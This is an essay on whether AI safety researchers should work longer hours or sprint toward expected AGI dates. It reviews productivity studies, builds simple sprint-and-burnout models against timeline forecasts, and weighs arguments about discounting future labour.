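At the same weekly hours, working without a day off reduced output by about 10%. If one takes both the hours curve and this rest-day penalty from the same regression in Pencavel's table, 70 hours over seven days produced about 10% more than 48 hours over six, a small gain for 22 extra hours. Pencavel says the 48-hour week produced slightly more, and Bye repeats this. That is true only if one subtracts the penalty from a different curve, which took no account of rest days and so already included part of the loss from Sunday work.

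Two smaller data sets give more mixed evidence. Among 43 women who cut the ends off heavy shell forgings for 25 to 63 hours a week, output rose linearly with hours, though this may be because the strongest women worked the longest. Records from the same kind of work show hourly output rising for the first four to six hours of a shift and then declining. One fitted curve puts it about a quarter below its peak after ten and a half hours, but the last hour still produced many shells.

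These figures probably understate the harm of long hours, since workers who fell ill dropped out of the data and the rest were trying to win a war. They may also miss harm that shows up later. A follow-up paper, *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (Pencavel, 2016), looked at neighbouring weeks together, on the hypothesis that a long week leaves too little time to recover and so lowers output in the next one.

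For AI safety, the shape of the curve is more useful than the 49-hour threshold. Fatigue affects researchers too, but nobody knows whether it sets in earlier or later for someone debugging code than for someone operating a lathe. Pencavel also counted only actual work, excluding meals, stoppages and setting up, so his hours aren't equivalent to hours in the office. When Niel Bowerman was a director at 80,000 Hours, his time tracker recorded only 75–85% of his hours in the office as work. At that rate, 49 hours of actual work would take 58 to 65 hours in the office.

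### Chief executives and consultants

Bye found only one data set that relates hours to output in office work. Researchers phoned the assistants of 1,114 chief executives to reconstruct how their bosses spent the week, then compared the hours with company sales. The executives worked 52 hours on average, and 10% more hours was associated with 3.3% higher company productivity. If the same relationship held from 40 hours to 60, the longer week would be associated with about 15% more output.

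The extra hours may not have caused the extra sales, because a thriving company can also give its chief executive more to do. Bye plotted the data without adjusting for other factors and saw sales level off shortly after 40 hours, but put little weight on a single graph. A chief executive's extra hour can also change what thousands of employees do, while a researcher's mostly adds to their own work.

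*Embracing, Passing, Revealing, and the Ideal Worker Image* (Reid, 2015) looked at consultants, whose work is closer to research because it is hard to measure. It draws on 115 interviews, performance reviews and data on who left an elite firm that expected total availability and 80-hour weeks. Some consultants worked 50 to 60 hours and let others assume they worked 80, as Boston University's *How Some Men in Business “Pass” as Ideal Workers* describes. They found local clients to avoid travel and didn't mention it when they left to see their families.

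ABA Journal's *Can workers get glowing reviews by 'passing' as workaholics?* reports that 31% of the men and 11% of the women, or roughly 20 men and two women, passed as workaholics while working less. Their reviews were as strong as those of colleagues who worked longer hours. People who openly asked for shorter hours got worse reviews.

A review is a manager's opinion, and this firm rewarded people for seeming committed, so the reviews don't establish that the extra 20 to 30 hours were worthless. During a stretch of nightly meetings from 2 to 4 a.m., one man received a poor evaluation for arriving at 8.30 a.m. instead of 8. The consultants with shorter weeks also relied on colleagues, who may have done some of the work. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Heaphy and Trefalt, 2024) likewise examines how 44 consultants drew on workplace relationships for help in protecting their time outside work.

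Reid's study is better evidence about what managers can detect than about output. Managers at this firm apparently could not tell a 55-hour week from an 80-hour one by its results. A research lead in AI safety has much the same problem, since a good idea and a bad one can take equally long to develop. Rewarding people for being online at midnight may therefore lead them to send more late-night messages without doing more research.

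### How long people can think hard

Elizabeth Van Nostrand, quoted by Bye, concluded that the studies she checked give no reason to believe the popular claim that nobody can concentrate intensely for more than about four hours a day. Cal Newport made that claim in *Deep Work*, relying on a 1993 paper by Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer about how experts practise. Van Nostrand checked the research behind the paper and found many tiny studies of monotonous tasks such as memorising digits.

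Experiments on learning provide firmer numbers, though for a narrower question. In one, postal workers learned to type codes of letters and numbers. Those who practised for one hour a day needed 34.9 hours on average, 30% less than the 49.7 hours needed by those who did two two-hour sessions a day. However, the group practising four hours a day finished in 12 days rather than 35, so a person with a close deadline might sensibly choose the less efficient schedule.

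The limit may also apply to each subject separately. Army trainees who studied telegraphy for four hours a day learned as much as others who studied it for seven, and spent the remaining hours on different subjects. By analogy, an AI safety researcher who has stopped making progress on a proof might still do useful work that afternoon by reviewing a colleague's code.

Bye trusts reports from productive people more than any of these studies. Such people commonly describe three to five hours a day of intense work on their main priority, followed by several hours of lighter work. The philosopher Will MacAskill guessed that the first three hours give about two-thirds of the value of an eight-hour day. If so, each of the other five hours is worth, on average, 30% as much as an early one. He doubted that working ten hours instead of eight added anything over the long term. Paul Graham, who co-founded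 the startup investor Y Combinator, said he could do the harder kinds of writing and programming for only about five hours a day, but could work "all the time" when he ran a startup.

Bye also knows people who do 8 to 12 hours of focused work a day. Most of them are chronically stressed about work, but she can't tell whether the long hours cause the stress or result from it. A reader of her review thought that how long people can work depends largely on the job. That reader could happily spend 12 hours on a hobby just as difficult as work, but was worn out by eight hours of meetings, unclear assignments and artificial deadlines.

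Four hours of focused work a day add up to more than many people expect. A doctoral student in philosophy calculated that four hours of undivided attention, five days a week, come to 320 hours over a 16-week university term. A friend of the student's, who tracked every hour, worked on 60–80% of the days in the year and averaged two hours on each, or roughly 440 to 580 hours a year. The friend was still one of the most productive young scholars the student knew. This case shows that a person can do a great deal of hard thinking in a short week, though it can't show that longer hours would have added nothing. Over a 16-week term, 60-hour weeks come to 960 hours. If people could do only four hours of hard thinking a day, two-thirds of that time would have to go to less demanding work.

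From this evidence, Bye guessed that the value of an extra hour drops steeply at around 40 to 50 hours a week, and that total output starts to fall somewhere between 50 and 70. She stressed that the guess rests on only two data sets, the munitions workers and the chief executives, and called her review "the blog equivalent of a null finding". The munitions data fit the upper part of the 50-to-70-hour range but not the lower part, since the factory's total output kept rising well past 50 hours. A peak near 50 is quite possible for mental work, but the evidence for it comes from people's accounts of their own days.

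### The case for trying 60 hours

One essayist in the effective altruism movement agrees that the research is poor but goes further, arguing that people who have only ever worked 30 to 40 hours a week should experiment with 60. The essayist reasons that many top performers work long hours, that extra work early in a career speeds up learning, and that the greatest impact comes from rare successes.

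The examples of top performers are mostly business leaders, artists and writers with long days and strict routines. These lists have survivorship bias because they leave out people who worked just as hard and failed. If 90% of startup founders work 60-hour weeks, about 90% of successful founders will too, even if the hours make no difference. Success can also make long hours easier, because it brings more interesting problems and more control over the day. Someone with unusual energy may both work longer and produce more per hour, so a less energetic person who copied the schedule would not get the same result.

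Even taken at face value, the essay's examples are mixed. The managers it quotes worked up to about 60 hours a week, while several people who wrote or did research found that their best work came from a few hours a day. The essayist acknowledges this and thinks the experiment is more promising for people in operations, entrepreneurship or community-building than for those in intellectual research.

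The argument about learning is stronger. A new researcher who finishes three small experiments a week instead of two sees more results and corrects more mistakes, and the skill gained makes later hours more valuable. Suppose, for illustration, that longer hours raise the yearly growth in someone's productivity from 20% to 25%. That person will be about 4% more productive per hour after one year than they would otherwise have been, 9% after two years and 23% after five. The benefit takes time to build up, so it is worth less to people who expect AGI soon. It also depends on feedback, so researchers learn little from extra hours spent waiting for a model to finish training. The typing experiment also suggests that cramming practice into fewer days can reduce how much people learn per hour.

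One argument for longer hours is that a person at the 99th percentile may have 100 times the impact of one at the 90th, so burnout is worth risking for a better chance of reaching the top. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, agrees that being exceptional matters a great deal. In *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that employers want outstanding people far more than merely great ones. But he also said that enjoying a job and finding it sustainable help predict whether someone will become really good at it.

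Even if nearly all the impact comes from outstanding careers, a reader still needs to know how much longer hours raise the chance of having one. The essayist's conclusion that survivorship bias matters less in that case therefore doesn't follow. For illustration, if an outstanding career has an impact of 100 and an ordinary one has an impact of 1, a person on normal hours with a 1% chance of an outstanding career has an expected impact of 1.99. If longer hours raise that chance to 1.5%, expected impact rises by 25%, and the longer hours are worthwhile as long as the added risk of a career-ending burnout stays below 20%. If they raise it only to 1.1%, an added risk of 5% cancels the gain. Studying survivors can't show which of these cases is closer to the truth.

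Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the online forum LessWrong, gives a different reason to work long hours. He thinks returns to effort increase in much of his organisation's work, partly because in some contests the winner takes everything, so the last bit of effort decides whether the rest was worth anything. This reasoning fits software products better than safety research. If two teams are about to find the same flaw in a testing method, the world benefits whichever gets there first.

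His other reason is coordination. People have to keep each other informed, and this takes roughly the same time however long they work, so a longer week leaves a larger share for the work itself. In his model of a company with 400 employees, each person produces about $1,000 of value in the first 40 hours of the week and $1,667 in the next 20. However, the model assumes that nobody gets tired and that everyone keeps up with everyone else. Large organisations avoid much of that coordination by dividing into departments.

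Coordination makes less difference to the gain from longer hours in the small teams common in AI safety. If everyone spends half an hour a week keeping up with each colleague, a member of a five-person team loses two hours. In the illustrative example, subtracting two units from both weeks leaves 45.5 for the longer week and 38 for the shorter one, which raises the gain from 19% to 20%. In a 21-person team, each member loses 10 hours and the gain is 25%. Habryka first wrote his argument as a memo to his own staff, and warned them that a boss has many reasons to conclude that employees should work harder. He also told them to ease off when extra effort adds little and to leave time for exploring other options.

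Karnofsky has suggested that people can often raise their output by at most around 25% by working harder. This is a rule of thumb, not a measurement, but it falls between the 15% implied by the chief executives and the 27–38% from the munitions factory. He argued that anyone who wants to achieve five or ten times as much has to get better at deciding what to skip. Bye likewise expects choosing the right work to matter much more than total hours.

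Luu replies in *Some reasons to work on productivity and velocity* that working faster doesn't prevent anyone from working on the right thing. The two gains multiply, so a researcher who switches to a project twice as valuable and also gets 19% more done produces 2.38 times the original value. This assumes that long hours don't make people worse at choosing projects, though they may well.

One reader thought the essay suited only the small group of people who care much more about their impact than about family, friends or other parts of life, have been comfortable working about 38 hours a week for at least a couple of years, and have no history of depression or other mood disorders. Those are sensible conditions for the experiment, because the essay's argument depends on burnout being unlikely or tolerable.

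### Operations work and hard thinking

The gain from a 60-hour week depends heavily on what the researcher does in the extra 20 hours. The table repeats the illustrative example with different values for those hours. In every row, each of the first 40 hours counts as one unit. The values are guesses based partly on the evidence above, and they cover a single week, excluding any long-term effect on health.

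| Type of work | Value of each hour from 41 to 50 | Value of each hour from 51 to 60 | Total units | Gain over 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.5 | 19% |
| Operations | 0.8 | 0.6 | 54 | 35% |
| Hard thinking | 0.25 | 0 | 42.5 | 6% |
| Hard thinking, with costly mistakes | 0.25 | −0.25 | 40 | 0% |

Operations work includes booking venues, paying staff, arranging visas and keeping computers running. Much of it consists of separate tasks with a clear end, which a tired person can often still do properly. The 35% gain is close to the upper estimate for the munitions workers, and it requires enough useful tasks to fill the extra hours.

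For hard thinking, such as designing an experiment or looking for a flaw in a safety argument, the early hours are probably the most productive and the late ones may produce very little. In the last row, the longer week produces exactly as much as the shorter one because each of the final 10 hours reduces output by a quarter of a unit. This might happen if the researcher settles on a bad design and has to undo it on Monday.

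Most AI safety jobs mix hard thinking and routine work. A researcher might think hard until lunch and spend the rest of the day cleaning data, answering questions and checking on experiments. Some late work is unusually valuable, because restarting a failed job at 9 p.m. can take ten minutes and save a whole night of computing. A researcher with plenty of tasks like these could gain a good deal from a longer week, but one with only a difficult proof left to do would probably gain little.

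People can test on themselves whether longer hours produce more. Bye wrote for 26 hours over six days, working one hour on two of the days, four hours on two and eight hours on two, and counted the words produced in each hour. Researchers would need a longer trial and a better measure than words, such as the number of experiments completed and later judged worth doing. Alternating three 40-hour weeks with three 60-hour weeks, and including any slow days that follow the longer weeks in their results, would catch some of the fatigue that a six-day test misses.

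## How the time remaining changes the case for a sprint

In *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (July 2022), Anna Salamon's first principle is that the right response depends on how long the emergency will last. Salamon co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. In her example, someone with five hours to fix a problem may be right to skip a night's sleep, but someone with a year should probably go to bed. People can get more done on a narrow task for a while by skipping meals, sleep, exercise and leisure, running up credit card debt or calling in favours from friends, which she described as borrowing from the future. The harm from a missed night's sleep appears the next day, while the harm from neglecting a friendship may take years. It often makes sense to suspend most of normal life in a short emergency, but life should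 look much closer to normal in a long one.

AI risk is hard to place on this scale. Salamon wrote that she would not be too surprised if the most dangerous period were only a couple of years away or more than thirty years away. To apply her principle, a researcher needs rough estimates of how much a sprint adds, how long recovery takes and how much time is left.

### A sprint that ends in burnout

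A simple model, invented here for illustration, combines these numbers. A researcher at a steady pace produces 1 unit of useful work a month. A sprinter produces 1 + g units a month for B months, burns out and produces nothing for R months, and then returns to 1 unit a month. The count stops when AGI arrives, on the assumption that human work no longer matters after that.

The sprinter's lead over the steady researcher after t months is:

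- g × t during the sprint;
- g × B − (t − B) during recovery, because the steady researcher catches up by one unit a month;
- g × B − R from then on.

Suppose the sprint adds 25% to monthly output, lasts 12 months and takes six months to recover from. The 25% is near the middle of the 15% to 38% range estimated above for moving from 40 hours a week to 60. The other two numbers are guesses.

| AGI arrives after | Steady total | Sprint total | Sprinter's lead |
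|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 | 7.5 | +1.5 |
| 12 months | 12 | 15 | +3 |
| 15 months | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 18 months | 18 | 15 | −3 |
| 36 months | 36 | 33 | −3 |
| 120 months | 120 | 117 | −3 |

The sprint and the steady pace produce the same total after 15 months, which is the break-even horizon. If AGI arrives sooner, the sprint produces more. From month 18 on, the sprinter stays 3 units behind, which is about 8% of a steady researcher's output over three years and 2.5% over ten.

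A larger gain can reverse the result. Someone who usually works 35 hours a week and moves to 60 produces 71% more if the extra hours are as productive as the earlier ones. At that rate, the sprinter is 8.6 units ahead after a year and loses 6 of those units during recovery, so the sprint produces more in total however much time remains.

A sprint stays ahead for good if g × B is greater than R. For a 12-month sprint with six months of recovery, g must exceed 50%. The 71% figure is well above that, but it assumes that output rises in proportion to hours, which was true of the munitions workers only up to about 49 hours a week. On their output curve, going from 35 hours to 60 raises output by roughly 45–58%. The sprinter would then finish nearly even, somewhere between 0.6 units behind and 0.9 ahead.

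The model also assumes that every sprint ends in burnout. If only half did, and the other sprinters returned to a steady pace without losing any output, a sprint that raised output by 25% would break even on average over a long period, because the gain (0.25 × 12) would equal the expected loss (0.5 × 6). If the risk of burnout were one in five, the average sprinter would come out 1.8 units ahead. The case against sprinting on a long timeline therefore depends on burnout being likely or recovery being slow, and there is too little evidence on AI safety workers to establish either.

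How long people can sprint before burning out is just as uncertain. In one online discussion among people worried about AI, a participant said that working well past 40 hours a week raises output for about 12 weeks and then backfires. Another, who had kept up that kind of schedule for far longer, did not believe it. A third had tried to work harder that year, accepting more burnout afterwards, but burned out almost at once, too soon for the trade to be worth it. If the sprint in the model lasts three months instead of 12, with the same six months of recovery, the sprinter gains only 0.75 units, loses the lead before the end of the fourth month and finishes 5.25 units behind.

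### When the date is uncertain

Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so a researcher has to weight each month of work by the chance that AGI won't have arrived by then. The simplest assumption is that the chance of arrival is the same every month.

Let q be the chance that AGI has still not arrived six months from now. The chance that it has not arrived after 12 months is then q², because it has to fail to arrive in two six-month periods in a row. Let A be the expected number of months of work in the first six-month period, after allowing for the chance that AGI cuts it short. The expected number in months 7 to 12 is A × q, and in months 13 to 18 it is A × q². The sprinter gains 0.25 units in each of the first 12 months and loses 1 unit in each of the next six, so the sprint pays if

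0.25 × (A + A × q) > A × q².

A cancels out, which leaves q² < 0.25 × (1 + q). This holds when q is below 0.64, so the sprint is worthwhile only if the chance of AGI within six months is above 36%. That threshold is a chance of about 7% each month, or a median time to AGI of just over nine months.

| Median time to AGI | Sprinter's expected lead, in units |
|---|---|
| 6 months | +0.5 |
| 12 months | −0.4 |
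| 2 years | −1.3 |
| 3 years | −1.8 |
| 5 years | −2.2 |

A median of nine months is well short of the 15-month break-even horizon because a sprinter has little time to gain anything if AGI arrives very early. The sprint adds only half a unit if AGI comes after two months, but loses 3 units if it comes after two years.

The break-even median also depends on the shape of the distribution. If all the probability is spread evenly over the next 24 months, the median is 12 months and the sprint exactly breaks even. The break-even median ranges from about nine months, when there is a long tail, to 15 months, when the date is certain. The fast view of AI progress in the earlier example gives a 75% chance of AGI within three years. Even someone certain of that view would have a median of 18 months and would do better at a steady pace.

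If the chance of AGI arriving is the same every month, the passage of time alone is no reason to start sprinting. A researcher who rejects the sprint in January and learns nothing new by June faces the same odds and should reject it again. Only new evidence about how close AGI is, or about their own capacity for long hours, would change that decision.

### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out skill growth. People learn more when they work longer hours, which makes an early sprint worth more than the table shows, but someone who spends six months away from a fast-moving field will return with some outdated knowledge.

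Some people who burn out never return to the field. Suppose 10% of sprinters leave permanently at the end of the 12 months. Even the sprint with a 71% gain, which came out ahead at every horizon before, now comes out behind on average if AGI is more than about 44 months away. The loss from leaving grows with every month the person would otherwise have worked, so this risk matters most for people with long timelines.

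The model also treats every unit of work as useful immediately, but a half-written paper or an unfinished testing tool may be worth nothing. The sprinter in the first example would finish a 15-unit project after 12 months, and the steady researcher would finish it after 15. If AGI arrives in month 14, only the sprinter will have finished. But if the project turns out to take 16 units, the sprinter burns out one unit short and finishes in month 19, three months after the steady researcher. People often underestimate how long research will take, so it is risky to sprint to finish a project that seems about a year from completion.

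Finally, every month of work has the same value in the model, although an hour of safety work might be worth more now than later, or the reverse.

### When the date is known

With a known deadline, the best time to sprint is at the end. If AGI were certain to arrive in exactly 36 months, a 12-month sprint at the start would leave the researcher in the first example 3 units behind. The same sprint in the last 12 months would leave them 3 units ahead, because the output lost to recovery would fall after the deadline. A researcher who gained 71% could sprint for a year, recover for six months, work steadily for six more and sprint for another year, finishing 11 units ahead.

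The advantage of sprinting last disappears quickly if AGI arrives later than expected. Three months after the sprint ends, the whole gain is gone, and after six months the sprinter is 3 units behind. If AGI instead arrives three months before the planned end, the researcher misses only 0.75 units of extra output. Ending the sprint a month too early therefore loses four times as much output as ending it a month too late. A researcher who is uncertain about the date by only a few months should plan to end the sprint on the date by which they think AGI is 80% likely to have arrived. Delaying the end by another month would then have a 20% chance of saving 1 unit and an 80% chance of losing 0.25 units, so the expected gain and loss are equal.

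Someone who wants to save their energy for the end needs a fairly good idea of when the end will come. A public argument in 2025 showed how little people agreed on that.

### The dispute over 2028

In June 2025, Valentine, a writer who had been part of the community around the forum LessWrong since 2011, proposed a date for easing off. *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) suggested that people should stop and seriously reconsider their focus on doom if January 2028 felt much like mid-2025. Valentine likened this to a stop-loss order, an investor's advance instruction to sell a share if its price falls to a set level. He wasn't asking anyone to change course in 2025.

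Valentine's argument resembles Salamon's first principle. If a house is on fire, it helps to alarm the people inside, because they have to act at once. If the house is sinking into quicksand over decades, keeping them alarmed only exhausts them. Valentine thought the AI risk community had been trying to frighten people into action for about 20 years. He compared its warnings to a Shepard tone, a repeating sound that seems to rise forever, and suspected that some of the fear came from old emotional pain. He admitted that he might be wrong and that the idea was hard to test.

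Oliver Habryka, whose case for long hours appears above, objected to the date. Most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought AGI was most likely to arrive between 2032 and 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would contradict few of their predictions. He estimated that the proposal made no sense under about 80% of the predictions people had put on record. He expected work to become gradually more intense as AI progress accelerated. He thought the time to reconsider would be when companies could no longer scale up AI just by spending more money and had to wait for more chips to be made. Another commenter expected that slowdown around 2030 and suggested 2032 or 2034 as a better checkpoint.

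Valentine accepted the correction. He had mostly heard people worry about AGI arriving within a few years and had not known that so many expected it later. But he disliked the thought of waiting a decade to find out whether the alarm was justified.

Benchmark scores may offer an earlier check on timelines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher 2025 benchmark scores than people who expected it later. Each year's scores are therefore some evidence about whose timelines are better. This evidence is limited, because someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think they measure little of what AGI requires.

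A second objection was that Valentine had the order backwards. One commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028* argued that people should relax more now and sprint harder as the end approaches, and called sprinting now and relaxing in 2028 "exactly the wrong policy". The commenter still wanted a few people to sprint at all times as a hedge, though fewer than were doing so in 2025, and made an exception for anyone who believed the end was less than two years away. The commenter would push past their own normal limits with one year left, but thought it was a bad idea to do so now.

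That advice matches the case of a known deadline. A field can also hedge more easily than one person can, because a few researchers can prepare for early arrival while the rest prepare for a longer wait. The two-year exception allows a sprint when the median is two years, which in the model is too long for a sprint to be worthwhile. The exception can be justified if recovery takes less than about four months or if the risk of burnout is below roughly 65%, and many people would consider at least one of those plausible.

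One commenter proposed that people who expected the world to end in 2027 should commit to relaxing in 2028, while those who expected it in 2030 or later should take a break in 2026 and then carry on. Another asked why anyone should wait until 2028, since people could relax at once without giving up any useful work. That would be true of time spent reading alarming news or worrying at a desk, but not of extra hours that produced good research.

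### Effort that does not depend on timelines

Another participant in the same discussion did not see this as a choice. They had been working about as hard as they knew how since 2015, and expected to do the same if their timelines became five years shorter or 15 years longer. They worked 50 hours in some weeks and 70 in others, depending on what was happening at work, such as users making demands or guests about to arrive for an event. As far as they could remember, they had failed every time they simply decided to work harder.

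If many people are like this, advice to raise or lower effort will have little effect on them. But they can still change their hours by choosing different projects, because someone who agrees to run an event in March has in effect agreed to work a long week then. One person replied with a warning that people often talk this way shortly before they burn out, and said they had once done so themselves.

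The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI, gave a different reason to pay less attention to timelines. She argued that a strong project is worth doing under a wide range of dates. She had seen people abandon projects that might have had their greatest effect in 2029, then spend months looking for faster ones that were usually worse. They were acting as if work after their median date would count for nothing. Someone who disagreed with her about the value of forecasts still thought people plan too much around a single year.

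Her argument is stronger on which project to choose than on how many hours to work. A campaign can be worth running whether AGI is two years away or ten, but the harm from burning out halfway through it is very different in the two cases.

### How far short forecasts have moved

*Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, published in December 2024, gave the end of 2027 as the median date for AGI, defined as AI able to do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022. In February 2026 the researcher who wrote it moved the median to the end of 2029, because the predictions for 2025 had been slightly too optimistic about AI and the real-world effects had been smaller than expected. After 14 months, the expected wait had grown from three years to nearly four. Anyone who had planned to sprint through 2027 based on the first forecast would have had to move the sprint to 2029.

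The researcher stood by the original recommendations, some of which were urgent. Someone planning to spend a year at an unimportant company to gain credentials, for example, should consider applying to an AGI company straight away. The advice on working hours was less urgent. The researcher thought that people would need to be in good shape late in the transition to advanced AI, and that a three-year timeline called for much the same habits as a ten-year one. The model partly supports this, since the year-long sprint leaves a person exactly as far behind after 36 months as after 120.

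Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027, has moved his AGI forecast both earlier and later. The last column of the table shows when someone who treated each forecast as a firm deadline would have begun a final 12-month sprint.

| When he gave the forecast | Milestone | Central date | Start of a final 12-month sprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | AGI | End of 2028 | Start of 2028 |
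| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Late 2028 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2027 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | About the start of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | Between early 2026 and early 2027 |

The dates are not strictly comparable, because a superhuman AI researcher is a harder goal than an automated coder. But forecasts for a single milestone have also changed a lot. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder more than a year earlier, three months after the group published the model behind the previous date. That model, described in the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), had put full coding automation about three to five years later than its predecessor did, largely because the group had become less optimistic about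 how much AI would speed up research before then.

Eli Lifland, another of the group's forecasters, shortened his timeline by more. In January 2026, his median for AI better than top experts at virtually everything was January 2035. In November, he and his colleagues gave that milestone a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. METR's findings at Anthropic had surprised the group. Lifland and colleagues explained that even their most aggressive forecast from August had put the chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November at less than 4%.

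People who relaxed when forecasts lengthened faced the same problem. In November 2025, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming during President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. He noted that even Kokotajlo now thought it unlikely this decade. Marcus may still be right about AGI, but the forecast he cited lasted less than a year.

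A researcher who sprinted or rested according to each forecast update would have changed plans several times in 18 months. A more sensible rule would be to change pace only when a forecast crosses a threshold that matters, such as the model's 36% chance of arrival within six months, though the next update may move the forecast back below it.

### Whether the latest forecasts justify a sprint

When the AI Futures Project published its November forecast, 2028 was a little under 14 months away. If the monthly chance of arrival is constant, a 35% probability of arrival before 2028 implies a median wait of about 22 months, and a 65% probability implies about nine. A year-long sprint with a 25% gain therefore breaks even only at the very top of the group's probability range.

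The answer also depends on the milestone at which a person's work stops being useful. Someone who designs and runs experiments may have much less to contribute once AI can do the research, so their deadline may be the arrival of the superhuman researcher. In the group's fuller computer model, that happens in February 2027, which would make a sprint worthwhile. Someone who negotiates with governments might have useful work to do for some time afterwards.

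Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported a consensus, even in that community, that extreme risks were more likely to be a few years away than a few months. One exception was Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking in a personal capacity. He saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government, but he did not give a number. The chance would have to be above 36% to justify the sprint in the model.

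There is also evidence that the forecasts rely on the wrong measurements. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) examined data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI in everyday work, and found that the tasks AI could reliably complete were much shorter than benchmark results had suggested. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could finish with 80% success also grew far more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario implied. Naam used little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, because the company had not released comparable figures. The two findings could both be true if AI has sped up well-defined tasks more than messy ones. In that case, AGI may be further off than the November forecast suggests, because much research is messy.

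The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took a position between these in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, and thought some people were now overreacting to evidence they should have acted on months earlier. He wrote that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it depends on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback. A researcher who sprints through 2027 and burns out at the end has a plan of the second kind, because if AGI has not arrived by then, they will spend the first half of 2028 recovering.

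## Whether work done now counts for more than work done later

A researcher who burns out loses future working hours, so the harm depends on how much those hours would have been worth. A discount rate on labour is the percentage by which an hour of work loses value for each year it is delayed. At 30% a year, an hour worked a year from now is worth 70% as much as an hour worked today, an hour worked in two years is worth 49% as much, and an hour worked in three years is worth 34% as much.

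At that rate, losing a year to burnout three years from now loses about a third as much value as losing the coming year. Ten years of work add up to 3.24 years at today's value, so the first year makes up 31% of the total and the fourth year 11%. Without discounting, each would make up 10%.

Discounting favours a sprint, because the extra hours come first and the lost ones later. But the discount rate has to be high to justify a sprint that ends in burnout. The 12-month sprint modelled earlier, which gains 3 units and then loses 6, produces a net gain only if work in the second year is worth less than half as much as work in the first.

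The main reason to expect a high discount rate is that the field is growing. As more people work on a problem, they do the most useful tasks first, so an extra hour probably adds less. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that the effective altruism community has grown 10–25% a year. If doubling the field halves the value of an extra hour, 25% annual growth implies a discount rate of 20%, and a 30% rate would require 43% growth.

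Some parts of AI safety have grown faster than that. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the working time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. Over a full year, that pace would imply a discount rate of nearly 60%. But the figure covers one company in an unusual year, and some of the increase came from researchers who moved from other work.

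But researchers' later work becomes more valuable as their skills grow. If a researcher becomes 20% more productive each year while an hour of work in the field loses 20% of its value, they contribute 96% as much next year as this year. The chance that AGI will make human work useless also lowers the value of later hours, but anyone who has already included it in their estimate of the time left shouldn't count it again.

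### Shlegeris's case for more burnout

In July 2022 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that runs AI safety experiments, used a discount rate to argue that a lot of burnout might be acceptable. He was replying to Anna Salamon in the comments on *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* Salamon had said that she saw burnout more often than she thought was best for reducing AI risk. Shlegeris asked how often would be best and suggested, without much confidence, that it might be quite often. His argument has these premises:

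- Some people are good enough to hire if they can work obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they work only 35.
- Some who try 60 hours will find it unsustainable, burn out and give up alignment work for good.
- Labour may be worth much less later, for example because many more people will want to work on alignment.

People just below the hiring bar may therefore do the most good, on average, by trying to work 60 hours a week and accepting the risk. The argument also relies on the unstated premise that they would achieve little without the job.

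An invented example shows how much depends on these premises. Over ten years, a person would produce 1 unit a year in the job or 0.3 units a year outside it. If they can't sustain 60 hours a week, they burn out after one year and produce nothing more. The table gives the lowest chance of lasting all ten years that would make the attempt worthwhile. In the second row, the organisation would otherwise hire a runner-up, who would also produce 0.3 units a year outside the job.

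| Who would do the job otherwise | No discounting | Discount rate of 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22% | Worthwhile even if burnout is certain |
| A runner-up who is 80% as productive | 56% | 42% |

With no runner-up and a 30% discount rate, Shlegeris's conclusion holds easily. One year in the job is worth slightly more than ten years outside it.

A good runner-up weakens the case because the person adds only 0.2 units a year by taking the job but still loses 0.3 units a year after burning out. If the runner-up were 95% as productive, the person would need a 79% chance of lasting, even with the discount. An influx of newcomers would strengthen the case by making later labour less valuable, but once they start applying, they also weaken it by making the person who is risking burnout easier to replace. The falling acceptance rate at MATS suggests that competition for places has grown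 since 2022, so the second row probably better describes a typical applicant now.

### Salamon's replies

Salamon doubted that a single engineering project was all that mattered, or that each person would be relevant for only a year or two. She agreed that if both were true, people working obsessively for 60 hours a week would probably produce more than the same people capped at 35.

She did not expect AGI within two years, and she thought the supply of labour was growing, but not at a crazy rate. Someone new to the field who kept learning could reasonably hope to be more productive in two years, enough to roughly offset the effect of people who joined later. An organisation would also want veterans who already knew its methods.

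Her own experience was a reason for caution. In 2009 she told herself that she needed to work hard for only about five years, or perhaps ten, because after that she would be a negligible part of the AI safety effort, so she thought it was fine to cut corners. Thirteen years later, she thought her share was still not negligible.

That is one person's experience, and Salamon joined when the field was tiny, so later arrivals may be easier to replace. Still, it shows how a discount rate can go wrong. A rate of 30% a year would make an hour of work in December 2026 worth about a fifth of an hour in July 2022. That seems far too low for anyone who studies how capable AI systems behave, because there were no comparable systems to study in 2022.

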